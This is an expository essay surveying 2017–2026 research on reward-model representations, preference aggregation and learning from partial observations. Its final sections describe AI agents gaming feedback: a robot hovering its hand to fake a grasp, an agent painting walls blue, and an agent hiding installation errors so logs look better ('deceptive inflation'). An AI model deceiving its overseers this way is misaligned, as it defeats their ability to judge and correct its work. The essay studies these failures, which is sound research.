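People's feedback can repair a representation only if it can still change the encoder. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) deliberately prevent feedback from doing so. They want a few reward models to serve many users, because validating a separate policy for each user of a medical device such as a powered exoskeleton would be burdensome. They first train an encoder on all users' recordings, without the labels, to predict how the state will change after each action. Then they freeze the encoder and use the labels, which mark short clips as good or bad, to group users and fit one scoring function per group. On simulated walking robots with few and noisy labels, this served users better than either one shared policy or a separate policy for each user.

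Freezing the encoder protects it from noisy labels but also prevents it from learning from accurate ones. This encoder can't collapse to a constant, because it has to predict changes in the raw state. But a robot's legs move in much the same way wherever it stands on a flat floor, so recording location would do little to improve the encoder's predictions. If the encoder doesn't record location, users who want the robot to stay out of the bedroom can't teach it that through their labels. The company that deploys the robot can increase the number of groups, but all of them use the same encoder.

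Reward models for chatbots usually keep the encoder trainable. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard design, in which the encoder is a language model that turns the prompt and response into a vector, a scoring layer sits on top, and training on people's comparisons adjusts both. Even if the original language model gave two different responses the same vector, fine-tuning could separate them, because the texts still differ.

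The network can learn a distinction from the comparisons only if they include pairs in which the difference affects people's choices and training changes the encoder enough to pick it up. For differences that the comparisons rarely test, the scores may depend mostly on the language model the developers started from.

### What reward models inherit from their base models

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, measured this dependence in ten leading reward models with publicly available weights, six built on Meta's Llama language models and four on Google's Gemma. The study builds on exhaustive token search, in which a reward model scores every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary as a reply to a prompt. Several of the same researchers had earlier used it with the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"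 A Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and a Llama-based one to variations of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

To find out whether this fit a pattern, Christian and colleagues used validated word lists from psychology. One list covers agency, which concerns individual goals and includes words such as "success" and "skills". Another covers communion, which concerns relationships and includes words such as "love" and "friends". The researchers scored these words as replies to 54 differently worded prompts, 27 asking for the best thing and 27 for the worst.

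On the prompt for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On the prompt for the worst thing, both differences reversed. A model that simply gave certain words high scores on every prompt would not show this reversal. The effect sizes were between 0.40 and 0.43 standard deviations, which the paper calls medium.

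Training pushes a chatbot towards the highest-scoring tokens, so those tokens matter most. On average, the top ten for Gemma-based models contained five communion words and no agency words, while the top ten for Llama-based models contained 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. Both groups had more communion words than agency words at the top, so the Llama-based models are biased towards agency only relative to the Gemma-based ones.

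A second set of word lists, based on moral foundations theory, gave less consistent results. When the prompts asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed when the prompts asked for the worst thing. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher in both cases, which is weaker evidence of a difference in values.

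Christian and colleagues then traced the agency and communion difference back to the language models themselves. Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B showed the same pattern in the probabilities they gave to the words, both after instruction tuning and before it. The researchers also expressed the difference between two language models as a reward. In the usual theory, training a base model on a reward r while penalising departures from the base gives each reply y a probability

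π(y) ∝ π_base(y) · exp(β · r(y)).

Here β sets how strongly the reward counts against that penalty. Rearranging this shows that, up to a constant, log(π₂(y) / π₁(y)) is proportional to the reward that would turn model 1 into model 2. Very unlikely tokens can have extreme ratios, so Christian and colleagues weighted each token's log ratio by its average probability under the two models. For the "greatest thing" prompt, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama was highest for "Freedom", and only a formatting symbol scored lower than "Love". "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, which ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with model size.

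### How much preference data it takes to close the gap

The ten public models differ in more than their base model, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They used identical settings for Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and varied only the preference data. They used the Skywork dataset, which had about 77,000 comparisons, and samples of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons from Unified Feedback.

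On Skywork, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start and narrowed over the first few thousand steps. It stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training, still well short of closing. The source of the data made little difference, but it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to largely remove the gap between Llama and Gemma.

Two further results suggest that this number isn't a general threshold. The researchers repeated the experiment with an Alibaba Qwen model whose preference for communion words was even stronger than Gemma's. Its gap with the other two models remained after 100,000 comparisons. They also found a large gap between the Llama and Gemma versions of public reward models that another group had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. However, that group's method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also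 preserve its biases.

The controlled runs are good evidence that the base model affects the scores, because nothing else differed between them. They are weaker evidence of how long the effect would last under other training methods. Christian and colleagues trained only small models, using low-rank adaptation, which limits how fine-tuning can change the network's weights. Retraining all the weights might close the gap sooner. The tests also mostly used one-word replies, although the earlier work found similar patterns in somewhat longer ones.

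None of this shows that the encoders merged anything. A reward model that scores "Freedom" above "Love" must represent the two words differently. Training also moved the scores in the expected directions, raising agency words such as "choice" in the Gemma-based model and communion words such as "families" in the Llama-based one. More likely, ordinary comparisons of chatbot answers seldom determine how much freedom matters relative to love, so the base model's tendencies remain. This resembles an underspecified feature, which more comparisons aimed at that question could fix. To demonstrate a merge, researchers would need two texts that people value differently but that the encoder represents identically.

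### Removing a feature on purpose

Engineers sometimes want a reward to ignore certain differences between answers, such as length or formatting. Several recent methods are designed to make the score insensitive to such features, so someone has to decide which features don't matter.

Yang and colleagues try to avoid naming those features in advance, since anticipating everything a chatbot might exploit is hard. In their method, CausalRM, an encoder splits the language model's vector into two parts, and the scoring layer receives only one of them. A second scoring layer learns to predict people's preferences from the other part, while the encoder learns to make that prediction fail. Another network learns to reconstruct the original vector from both parts, so the encoder can't simply discard information.

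The paper calls the first part causal and the second non-causal. On held-out mathematics comparisons, CausalRM picked the preferred answer 70.1% of the time, compared with 67.9% for a standard reward model. The gain was slightly larger on datasets that differed from the training data, at 85.6% compared with 83.0%. CausalRM's average score hardly changed with the length of the solution, whereas the other reward models tended to score longer solutions lower.

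To test whether the models relied on a superficial cue, Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data. In the test data, they added it to 30% of each. The standard model's accuracy fell by 11.4 percentage points, and CausalRM's by 1.7.

That is a strong result, but the training objective doesn't fully explain it. When only one of two training answers had the phrase, that answer was preferred 94% of the time (0.64 against 0.04). A feature that predicts preferences so well should end up in the part that the scoring layer receives, because the method removes predictive information from the other part. The objective doesn't distinguish a good reason for a preference from a cue that happens to accompany it. The people who labelled the data and the researchers who chose the tests still make that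 distinction. In a setting where users like a polite opening, the same phrase might be a reason to prefer the answer.

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) directly name Markdown formatting, such as bold text and lists, as the unwanted feature. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites another network's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. A language model writes 500 pairs of answers with the same words, one with Markdown formatting and one without. The researchers then find the ten features that respond most strongly and consistently to the formatting, and set them to zero whenever the reward model scores an answer, without retraining the model.

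They tested this on six reward models with a benchmark that varies the formatting of correct and incorrect answers:

| Which answer has the better formatting? | Average change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The incorrect one | +7.3 |
| Neither | −1.0 |
| The correct one | −5.1 |

Sun and colleagues attribute the loss in the last row to removing a shortcut, since the models had partly been choosing correct answers for their formatting. That is reasonable when the aim is to judge correctness. But formatting can make an answer better, for example by separating the steps of a recipe or marking where code begins.

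A transfer test suggests that the method can remove more than a shortcut. Sun and colleagues removed the features they had found in one reward model from another, called Tulu. Tulu's accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3% when the incorrect answer had the better formatting, but fell from 91.9% to 54.2% when the correct answer did, and from 73.8% to 63.4% when the formatting was the same. They acknowledge that the removed features may include signals Tulu uses to judge clarity or structure. A cruder method, which subtracted the average difference between formatted and plain answers from the network's activity, did worse still. It lowered overall accuracy to between 47.6% and 59.5%, because that difference also contained information about content.

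### Who says that a feature is irrelevant?

In SteerRM, the researchers decide what counts as style when they write the instructions for the paired answers. Whatever differs within a pair is treated as style, and the rest counts as content. They used the same procedure to remove sensitivity to politeness. Removing it makes sense for a reward model that checks facts, but much less sense for one that trains a customer-service assistant.

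*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) also uses sparse autoencoders, to suppress features that change a reward model's preference when the meaning of the answers stays the same. The paper defines a change as preserving meaning only if people's preferences also stay the same, but the researchers decide which changes qualify. They include short added phrases that warn about an answer or vouch for it, though a reader might reasonably prefer a correct answer without a misleading warning attached.

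A gentler approach leaves the distinction in place and retrains the model to score it differently. *RewardExplainer* (2026) looks for patterns that seem to drive a reward model's preferences and treats some as biases. For each bias, it rewrites the rejected answer to include the pattern, leaves the preferred answer unchanged, and fine-tunes the reward model on the result. This teaches the model that the pattern doesn't make a worse answer better. But if the pattern appears mostly in rejected answers, the model could learn to penalise it instead of ignoring it. Someone still has to judge which patterns are biases.

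Mistakes in that judgement tend to show up on examples where the feature goes along with quality. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports that two earlier methods for removing length bias improved accuracy when people preferred the shorter answer, but often reduced it when they preferred the longer one. The paper's method largely avoided this trade-off. Measuring the two cases separately helps because a single overall accuracy can hide a loss for people who had good reason to want a longer answer.

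In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) assume that spurious and non-spurious hidden variables generate the text. They then prove that an algorithm can recover the non-spurious ones from data, even without a proxy for the spurious ones. If the assumptions hold, engineers don't need to list every unwanted feature. But the proof assumes that each variable is already either spurious or not. One user may want a thorough explanation and another a quick answer, so length can be a legitimate reason for one person's preference and a distraction for another's.

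## Does a finer representation always give a better reward?

A more detailed representation lets a reward model separate more responses, but it can also expose more disagreement. If one user likes long answers and another likes short ones, a model that records length has to find scores that suit both. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits a reward's error into a part that shrinks with detail and a part that can grow with it. The paper concludes that the best representation may lie between the coarsest and the finest. The split is exact, but it doesn't show that extra detail makes the best available reward worse.

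### Splitting the error in two

Suppose many annotators compare two responses, y and y′, to the same prompt. The split uses three probabilities for each pair:

- p, the pooled preference, is the probability of preferring y to y′, averaged over annotators.
- p_φ is the average of p over all pairs that φ maps to the same two descriptions.
- q is the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives for the score difference r(y) − r(y′).

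The cost of predicting a probability b when the true one is a is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(a ‖ b) = a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b)),

which is zero only if a and b are equal. A reward's excess loss is L(r) − L*, where L(r) is its average prediction loss and L* is the lowest loss possible for a predictor that knows every p. Dong and colleagues prove that

L(r) − L* = E[KL(p ‖ p_φ)] + E[KL(p_φ ‖ q)],

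where E averages over prompts and pairs of responses.

The first term, embedding loss, measures the preference information lost when φ merges responses. The second, agreement cost, measures how badly the scores fit the preferences that remain. The two add up exactly because a reward computed from φ must give the same q to all response pairs with the same two descriptions, so only their average preference affects the fit.

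### Three responses in a cycle

Majority preferences among annotators can form a loop, called a Condorcet cycle, even when each annotator is consistent. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, give the standard example of three equal groups who rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three groups prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

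If φ merges A and C, the merged cell beats B two-thirds of the time when it holds A and one-third of the time when it holds C. The average is one half, so p_φ is one half for every pair. Equal scores fit that perfectly and the agreement cost is zero. But the true preference is two to one for each pair of distinct responses, so the embedding loss per distinct pair is

KL(2/3 ‖ 1/2) = (2/3) log(4/3) + (1/3) log(2/3) ≈ 0.057 nats.

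(A nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits.)

If φ distinguishes all three responses, the embedding loss is zero. To fit the preferences, the reward would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A, each by log 2 ≈ 0.69. No three scores can do this, because the differences around a loop add up to zero. By symmetry, the best fit scores all three equally, which again predicts one half for every pair and loses 0.057 nats.

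| Representation | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total per distinct pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C merged | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| All three separate | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

Separating the responses moves the loss from one column to the other without changing the total. More generally, a scoring function can ignore the extra detail and give two newly separated responses the same score, so any reward available on the coarser representation is also available on the finer one. The lowest achievable total therefore can't rise. The agreement cost of the best reward may go up, but never by more than the embedding loss goes down.

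### What the lower bound can show

The case for an intermediate representation rests partly on a lower bound. For rewards whose prediction for each pair is no further from one half than p_φ, Dong and colleagues prove that

L(r) − L* ≥ 2e + ½ℓ²P.

Here e is the average squared difference between p and p_φ. P is the probability that three random responses form a cycle in which each beats the next with p_φ at least ½ + δ, where each cycle is weighted by the smallest value of p_φ(1 − p_φ) among its pairs. The analyst chooses the margin δ, and ℓ = log((1 + 2δ)/(1 − 2δ)) is the corresponding score difference. The second term appears because matching the preferences in such a cycle would require score differences that add up to at least 3ℓ, but the score differences around a cycle add up to zero.

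As φ becomes finer, e falls or stays the same. Dong and colleagues show that a lower bound on P moves in the opposite direction, although P itself may not. But a lower bound on the loss can change while the loss stays the same. In the three-response example with δ = 1/6, the bound is 0.056 nats per distinct pair when φ merges A and C and 0.018 when it separates all three, but the actual loss is 0.057 in both cases.

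### Repeated rounds of training

An engineer might train φ and g together, hoping to find the best balance automatically. Dong and colleagues study this joint training as a series of rounds. In each round, an algorithm fits the reward to comparisons of the current responses, then makes high-scoring responses more common by multiplying each response's probability by a factor proportional to exp(βr).

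For a given φ, the error e then changes by the covariance between how badly φ blurs a pair and how much more common that pair has become. If the reward favours responses that φ blurs badly, e goes up. The chance of meeting a cycle changes in a similar way, and the fitting step controls neither change. In a simulation of ten rounds, embedding loss and total loss both grew, while the agreement cost rose or fell depending on the size of the representation.

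Dong and colleagues also prove that the process can settle only when the reward gives all remaining responses the same score. This result depends on an update rule that does not keep responses near their starting distribution, whereas chatbot training usually penalises departures from the base model. The result also concerns data that shifts between rounds. On a fixed set of comparisons, training φ and g together directly targets the total loss, though it may not find the minimum.

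### Jokes, sushi and chatbot answers

The experiments used simulated annotators and three real datasets: Jester (ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of types of sushi) and MT-Bench (human judgements of chatbot dialogues). For the real data, a small pretrained sentence encoder turned each joke, sushi type or dialogue response into a vector. Dong and colleagues varied the number of dimensions and gave one score to each group of items with the same representation. As the number of dimensions grew, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose, and the total of the two was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

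Extra detail alone can't cause a rise in the total at higher dimensions. If each finer grouping only splits the groups of the coarser one, as the theory assumes, its best scores fit at least as well as the coarser grouping's. The researchers fitted the scores by gradient descent, which may have stopped short of the best ones. When they tested direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, they kept the language model fixed and averaged its implied scores within each group, so nothing adapted to the finer representation.

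A coarser representation can be the better choice when data is limited, but these experiments don't test that, because on the real datasets the researchers measured fit on the full dataset rather than on held-out comparisons. The encoders were also much simpler than the fine-tuned language models used in modern reward models. In every experiment, the researchers evaluated rewards by how well they fit pooled preferences. They didn't train a system on these rewards and ask people whether they liked the result.

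### Hiding a disagreement doesn't settle it

A representation that puts every response in one cell has an agreement cost of zero, but its reward gives every response the same score. Merging A and C has a milder version of the same effect. Two of the three groups still prefer C to A, but the reward now scores them equally, and an engineer who looked only at the agreement cost would see no sign of conflict. When the responses are separated, the agreement cost at least shows that no single score fits everyone.

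Disagreement can also disappear before training starts. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a pipeline that checks human labels against a trusted reward model and corrects or down-weights labels that form cycles contradicting that model. This makes sense if a cycle comes from careless labelling. But if it comes from three groups with different tastes, which group's labels get changed depends on the trusted model.

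Cycles are easy to find in theory. For three responses, Liu and colleagues estimate that about 6% of all possible mixes of rankings produce one. If people's rankings are independent draws from a certain family of random models, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. (Dong and colleagues cite this as a result about the number of annotators, but it concerns the number of responses.) However, a single cycle among thousands of responses may do very little harm.

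*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) provides the best measurement of the loss, using 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two chatbots. The votes contained more cyclic structure than chance would explain (p = 0.008), but the best single set of scores lost only 0.0034 bits per comparison, or about 0.0013 after correcting for sampling noise. The three-response example loses 0.082 bits, about 60 times the corrected figure. The items compared were whole chatbots, so individual answers to one prompt may produce stronger cycles.

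One way to avoid agreement cost is to stop scoring individual responses. Nash learning from human feedback, which Liu and colleagues analyse, predicts which of two responses people will prefer and trains a language model to produce responses people prefer to a rival model's. A pairwise predictor can match p_φ exactly, so only the embedding loss remains. In the three-response cycle, the trained model would produce each response a third of the time. But if a majority prefers one response to each of the others, the fully optimised model produces only that one, however much the minority dislikes it.

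### When the annotator's circumstances are missing

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's feedback but isn't an input to the reward model. Its example is a chatbot that advises high-school students on applying to college. Most of the chatbot's users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their comparisons teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which slightly helps most users but badly hurts the students who need it.

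Suppose 80% of students have high incomes and prefer an answer that leaves out the grant, while the other 20% prefer one that includes it. A reward that scores the first answer log 4 ≈ 1.39 higher predicts the 80% exactly. Embedding loss and agreement cost are both zero, yet a chatbot following this reward leaves out information that some students depend on. Dong and colleagues' split starts from the pooled preference p, which already merges the two groups, so neither term reflects the problem.

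A record of the student's income would help here, where more detail about the answers wouldn't, because the reward could then favour different answers for different students. The same is true of the three groups in the cycle. More detail about the responses exposes the cycle, which more detail about the people would remove, because each group has a consistent ranking that a separate reward can represent.

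*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies a way to do this without asking for people's income or group. A model infers a new person's reward from a few of their comparisons. In the paper's setting, everyone has their own weights but shares the same φ, so the model can't learn a preference between two responses that φ represents identically.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if the context stays hidden, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability of beating another response. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a reward that can give each response any score. The Borda count reflects how often people prefer a response, but not how much it matters to them. If the grant information has a value of −1 to each high-income student and 20 to each low-income student, its average value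 is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2. Fitting a reward to numerical ratings by least squares would recover that average, but no method that uses only comparisons can always do so. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that giving full weight to the most extreme preferences also has dangers.

The Borda count can rank one response first even when majorities prefer another response to every alternative. In an example based on Xing's, people prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time and B to C 88% of the time. A beats both B and C, but its average win rate is 60% and B's is 64%, so Bradley-Terry training puts B first. Xing shows how this can happen when A is the best response but its advantages are hard to notice, while the difference between B and C is obvious.

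### Learning a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each response a distribution of possible scores. One version predicts a mean and a variance, and another predicts a probability for each of several fixed scores. A wide distribution suggests that something outside the model's input affects how people judge the response.

They tested this on a public dataset in which raters had chosen the more helpful and honest answer in one half and the more harmless answer in the other. The reward model's input didn't include which instruction the raters had followed. In the mean-and-variance version, the responses explained 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined, so the method detected the effect of the missing instruction.

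They then gave the models pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. A cautious version scored each answer by the 1st percentile of its score distribution instead of the mean.

| Reward model trained on both halves | Preferred the harmful answer | Matched raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | 30.5% | 68.4% |
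| Mean and variance, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed scores, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Without caution, both distributional models did worse than the single score, so the improvement came from the caution. Caution suits this case because the contested answers were harmful. It would probably make the Pell Grant problem worse, because annotators also disagree about information on the grant, and that information would lose points as a result. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend that designers first look at the responses with wide distributions to understand the disagreement.

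Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that comparisons don't fix the scale of such a model. Doubling every mean and standard deviation, or adding a constant to every mean, leaves all predictions unchanged. Neither change affects the share of explained variation or the cautious ranking, but you can't tell from the scores whether a response is good in absolute terms. They solve this by adding two labels per response, which record whether it passes a low and a high standard of quality. In their experiments on real data, other reward models or language-model judges supplied these labels, so the result also depends on what those models can distinguish.

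### What a split vote can mean

A wide distribution still doesn't show why people's answers differ. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) show in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that an even split in anonymous votes fits three situations, which can't be distinguished by collecting more votes of the same kind. Half the annotators may firmly prefer one response and half the other, every annotator may be choosing at random, or everyone may consider the responses equal but have no way to say so. The first situation calls for personalised rewards, the second for averaging out the noise, and the third for asking a different question.

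Two changes to data collection can distinguish the three situations. The first is to ask the same person twice, which reveals firm preferences because people with firm views agree with themselves more often than they agree with others. If half the annotators always choose A and half always choose B, two different people disagree 50% of the time but nobody disagrees with themselves. If everyone chooses at random, both rates are 50%. The second change is to let people abstain or declare a tie, which identifies the third situation. Saravanan and colleagues confirmed this only on synthetic data, and the repeat test assumes that a person's second answer doesn't depend on the first. Annotators who remember their first choice and stick to it will seem to have firmer preferences than they do.

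Similar confusion can arise when language models supply the judgements. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that cycles in a language model's choices can come from pooling several internally consistent rankings, and that a suitable statistical model can separate them.

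## What happens when the reward sees only evidence of the outcome?

Some merges happen before anyone picks a feature or trains an encoder. A camera image, a log file, a test result and a medical record are all evidence of what happened, and different events can leave the same evidence. A reward computed from the evidence alone gives those events the same score. The people who give feedback often have only that evidence too, in which case their answers can't correct the score.

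### A hand between the camera and the object

Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots on human comparisons. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes one from that project that was supposed to grasp objects. It instead learned to hold its hand in front of the object, which looked like a grasp from the camera's position.

A single camera gives little information about depth, so a hand hovering in front of the object looked identical or nearly identical to a hand closed around it. Raters picked the clips that looked like grasping, which gave the robot no reason to actually grasp the object, since that was harder than hovering.

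The team responded by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped raters judge depth. This repair works whether the reward network received positions or images. If it received the positions of the hand and the object, it could already have expressed the difference and lacked only the comparisons to learn it from. If it received the same images as the raters, the lines also added information missing from its input.

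DeepMind (2017), OpenAI's partner in the project, wrote that a person can spot and correct undesired behaviour in this kind of training. But a person can do this only when the behaviour looks undesired in the clip. Someone did notice the false grasp, but the raters' answers had been encouraging it.

### Blue blocks and blue paint

Better ratings alone would not fix this. In *What You See Isn't Always What You Want*, Turner (2019) imagines a reward equal to the score that a wise and moral person would give each camera image after long thought. That person couldn't say whether an all-black image is good, because that depends on what is happening in the dark. An image of people dying is also ambiguous, because it might be real or an expert fake.

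Whether a reward on images works therefore depends on what the agent can do. A newsletter summary posted under the essay describes an agent that should gather all the blue blocks in a room and is rewarded for having blue in view. This might work very well if the agent can only pick up and move blocks, but not if it also has a brush and blue paint. Suppose the gathered blocks fill 2,000 pixels of a 10,000-pixel image. The agent could then get more reward by painting a wall blue and looking at it from close up, so that blue fills all 10,000 pixels.

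The reward is the same in both rooms. In the first, the agent can't produce a very blue image without gathering blocks, so it does no harm that the reward doesn't depend on where the blue comes from. The paint adds bad states that score as high as good ones, or even higher. An engineer who has tested a reward on one robot therefore can't assume that the reward will still work after the robot gets a new tool or becomes better at planning.

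Turner limits the argument to farsighted, capable agents and to rewards that depend on the current observation or a short run of recent ones. A reward on the whole history could penalise the painting if the camera recorded it. Turner also exempts the method of Christiano and colleagues because people judge clips rather than single images. The exemption is only partial, because the method's reward network still scores one step at a time (or, in Atari games, the last four observations). Their paper suggests that a network with memory could score the whole sequence when single observations leave too much out.

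### What people teach when they see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a formal account of feedback from a person with a limited view. The agent has access to the full sequence of states s, but the person sees only the observations O(s). From observations o, the person forms a belief B(s′ | o), the probability that the true sequence was s′. If G(s′) is the true total reward of a sequence, the person values what they see at

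Σ B(s′ | o) · G(s′),

summed over all the sequences s′ that might have happened. They then choose between two sets of observations by the Bradley-Terry rule, using these values.

The standard learning algorithm assumes that the person saw everything. With unlimited comparisons, and if each state always produces the same observation, it learns

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′),

up to a constant. Two sequences that look the same to the person get the same learned value, even if the reward network's input distinguishes them perfectly. The merge is then in the teaching and not in φ. The network could express the difference, but none of the person's answers depend on it.

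The learned value is an average over what might have happened, weighted by the person's beliefs. In the earlier example of a cell with one good and one bad state, the weights came from how often each state appeared in the data. The person's beliefs can be wrong from the start, and they may not change when training changes the agent's behaviour. Lang and colleagues note that the problem would disappear if the person knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly about its effects, but they consider this unrealistic.

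### Hidden errors and needless detail

In the first example, an agent has to install a piece of software, and a person judges the agent by a log. The agent can install the software openly, install it with a command that hides error messages, or skip it. A failed installation with hidden errors leaves the same log as no attempt.

Suppose, for illustration, that a person who finds no message about the installation thinks each explanation equally likely:

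| What happened | Log | True value | Value the person infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation succeeded, openly or with errors hidden | Success message | 6 | 6 |
| Open installation failed | Error message | −4 | −4 |
| Installation failed with errors hidden | No message | −5 | −2.5 |
| Agent skipped the installation | No message | 0 | −2.5 |

If installations succeed half the time, installing openly is worth 1 on average, and appears to be worth that much. Hiding errors is worth 0.5 but appears to be worth 1.75, so training favours it. A person who thought a missing message was more than 80% likely to mean a hidden failure would prevent this, because they would value a missing message below −4 and installing openly would look better.

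Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when an agent makes its results look better by causing the person to overestimate them more than under the best policy. The opposite fault is overjustification, in which the agent reduces the person's underestimates but gets worse results. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends an hour-long meeting proving how much work they did last week, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

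They prove that if standard training produces a policy that isn't truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy doesn't look optimal to the person, the trained policy must show at least one of these faults. How good a policy looks equals how good it is, plus the person's average overestimate, minus their average underestimate. The trained policy looks better than the optimal one but is worse, so the person must overestimate it more or underestimate it less.

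A second example shows that there may be no right amount of suspicion. The agent installs a package that prints nothing when it succeeds and an error when it fails. The agent can also turn on detailed logging, which proves success but clutters the log. If the person assumes that an empty log means the agent did nothing, training favours detailed logging. If the person trusts empty logs, the agent does better by skipping the installation, because this always leaves an empty log and never risks an error. As long as an error message looks worse than an empty log, no level of trust gives quiet installation the highest reward, although it is what the person wants.

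### Telling the algorithm what the person could see

An algorithm could correct for the person's limited view if it knew their beliefs B. Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated person in four versions of the two examples. Standard training missed the best behaviour every time, while an algorithm that knew B found it in three of the four. In one of those three, the feedback in theory didn't contain enough information, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success to luck.

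In the first example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent hid errors. If the person thinks hidden and open success are equally likely and values the log at 6, both could be worth 6. But hidden success could also be worth 106 and open success −94, because the average is still 6. Even unlimited comparisons can't distinguish these possibilities, and an algorithm that learns the second will teach the agent to hide errors.

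In general, feedback cannot rule out a change to the true reward that leaves the expected value of every observation the same. The set of these changes is ker B ∩ im Γ, where ker B contains the changes that average to zero under the person's beliefs, and im Γ contains those that can be written as a sum of rewards over states. In the second example, this set contains only zero, so the comparisons determine the true reward. Lang and colleagues also prove that in such cases, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred reward.

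Somebody would still have to find out what the person believes. People don't form beliefs about every detail of a complicated system, so Lang and colleagues suggest modelling their expectations about the features that matter for the reward. Somebody would then have to choose those features. The paper also mentions adding some expensive judgements from people who can see everything, or letting people question the system about what it did, although it isn't yet clear how to get reliable answers from it.

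### Identical images get identical rewards

The learned reward can also have a limited view. *Rewarding DINO* (Krack, Jülg and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to score progress toward a written goal, such as opening a door, from two camera images. An existing network with frozen weights encodes the images, and a small trained network turns the result into a score. The training data came from simulated tasks with known rewards, so training didn't depend on fallible raters.

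Krack and colleagues state that the model can assign the same reward to identical images when the images don't show part of the state that matters for the task. Two cameras make this less likely, and in the simulated tasks they usually showed the whole scene. But the model can't identify the exact frame in which an object slips from the robot's gripper. It correctly picked which of two situations had the higher true reward more than 80% of the time when the rewards differed by between 0.06 and 0.7 on a normalised scale. Accuracy fell for larger differences, which should have been easier to judge. Krack and colleagues explain that the situations just before and after a robot undoes a finished task can look alike but have very different rewards.

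When Krack and colleagues used the model to train robots, they kept a separate signal for success and added the model's score only as a hint about progress. Each step earned an extra γφ(s′) − φ(s), where φ(s) here is the model's score. Over a long run these extras cancel, leaving only a term for the starting position, so in theory they don't change which policy is best. Krack and colleagues warn that this guarantee assumes a score based on the true state, not on images. Even if the guarantee holds, training still requires the success signal. The simulator supplied it in their experiments, but a robot in someone's kitchen would need another way to detect that the task was done.

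### Scoring beliefs instead of images

Memory can distinguish situations that look the same now. Suppose a robot's task is to put a cup in a cupboard, and the final image shows only a closed door. A reward based only on that image can't depend on whether the cup is inside. If the system has a record of the arm carrying the cup in and coming out empty, it can infer that the cup is probably there.

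Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, analyse rewards of this kind. At each step, the system holds a belief b, which gives a probability b(s) to every possible state s. It predicts how its last action changed the world, then adjusts the probabilities to fit the new observation. The reward for action a is

r_b(b, a) = Σ b(s) · r(s, a),

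summed over all states. If a cup in the cupboard is worth 10 and a cup anywhere else is worth 0, a belief of 90% gives a reward of 9.

This reward can differ between two histories that end in the same image, but it depends on a model of how the world works. Zolnouri and Cayci trace how errors in that model affect the beliefs, then the features used in comparisons, and then the reward's weights. As people answer more questions, the error from having few comparisons shrinks, but the error from a faulty model of the world remains.

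Errors in belief can also build up, because each belief starts from the last one. The paper bounds this build-up if

α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1.

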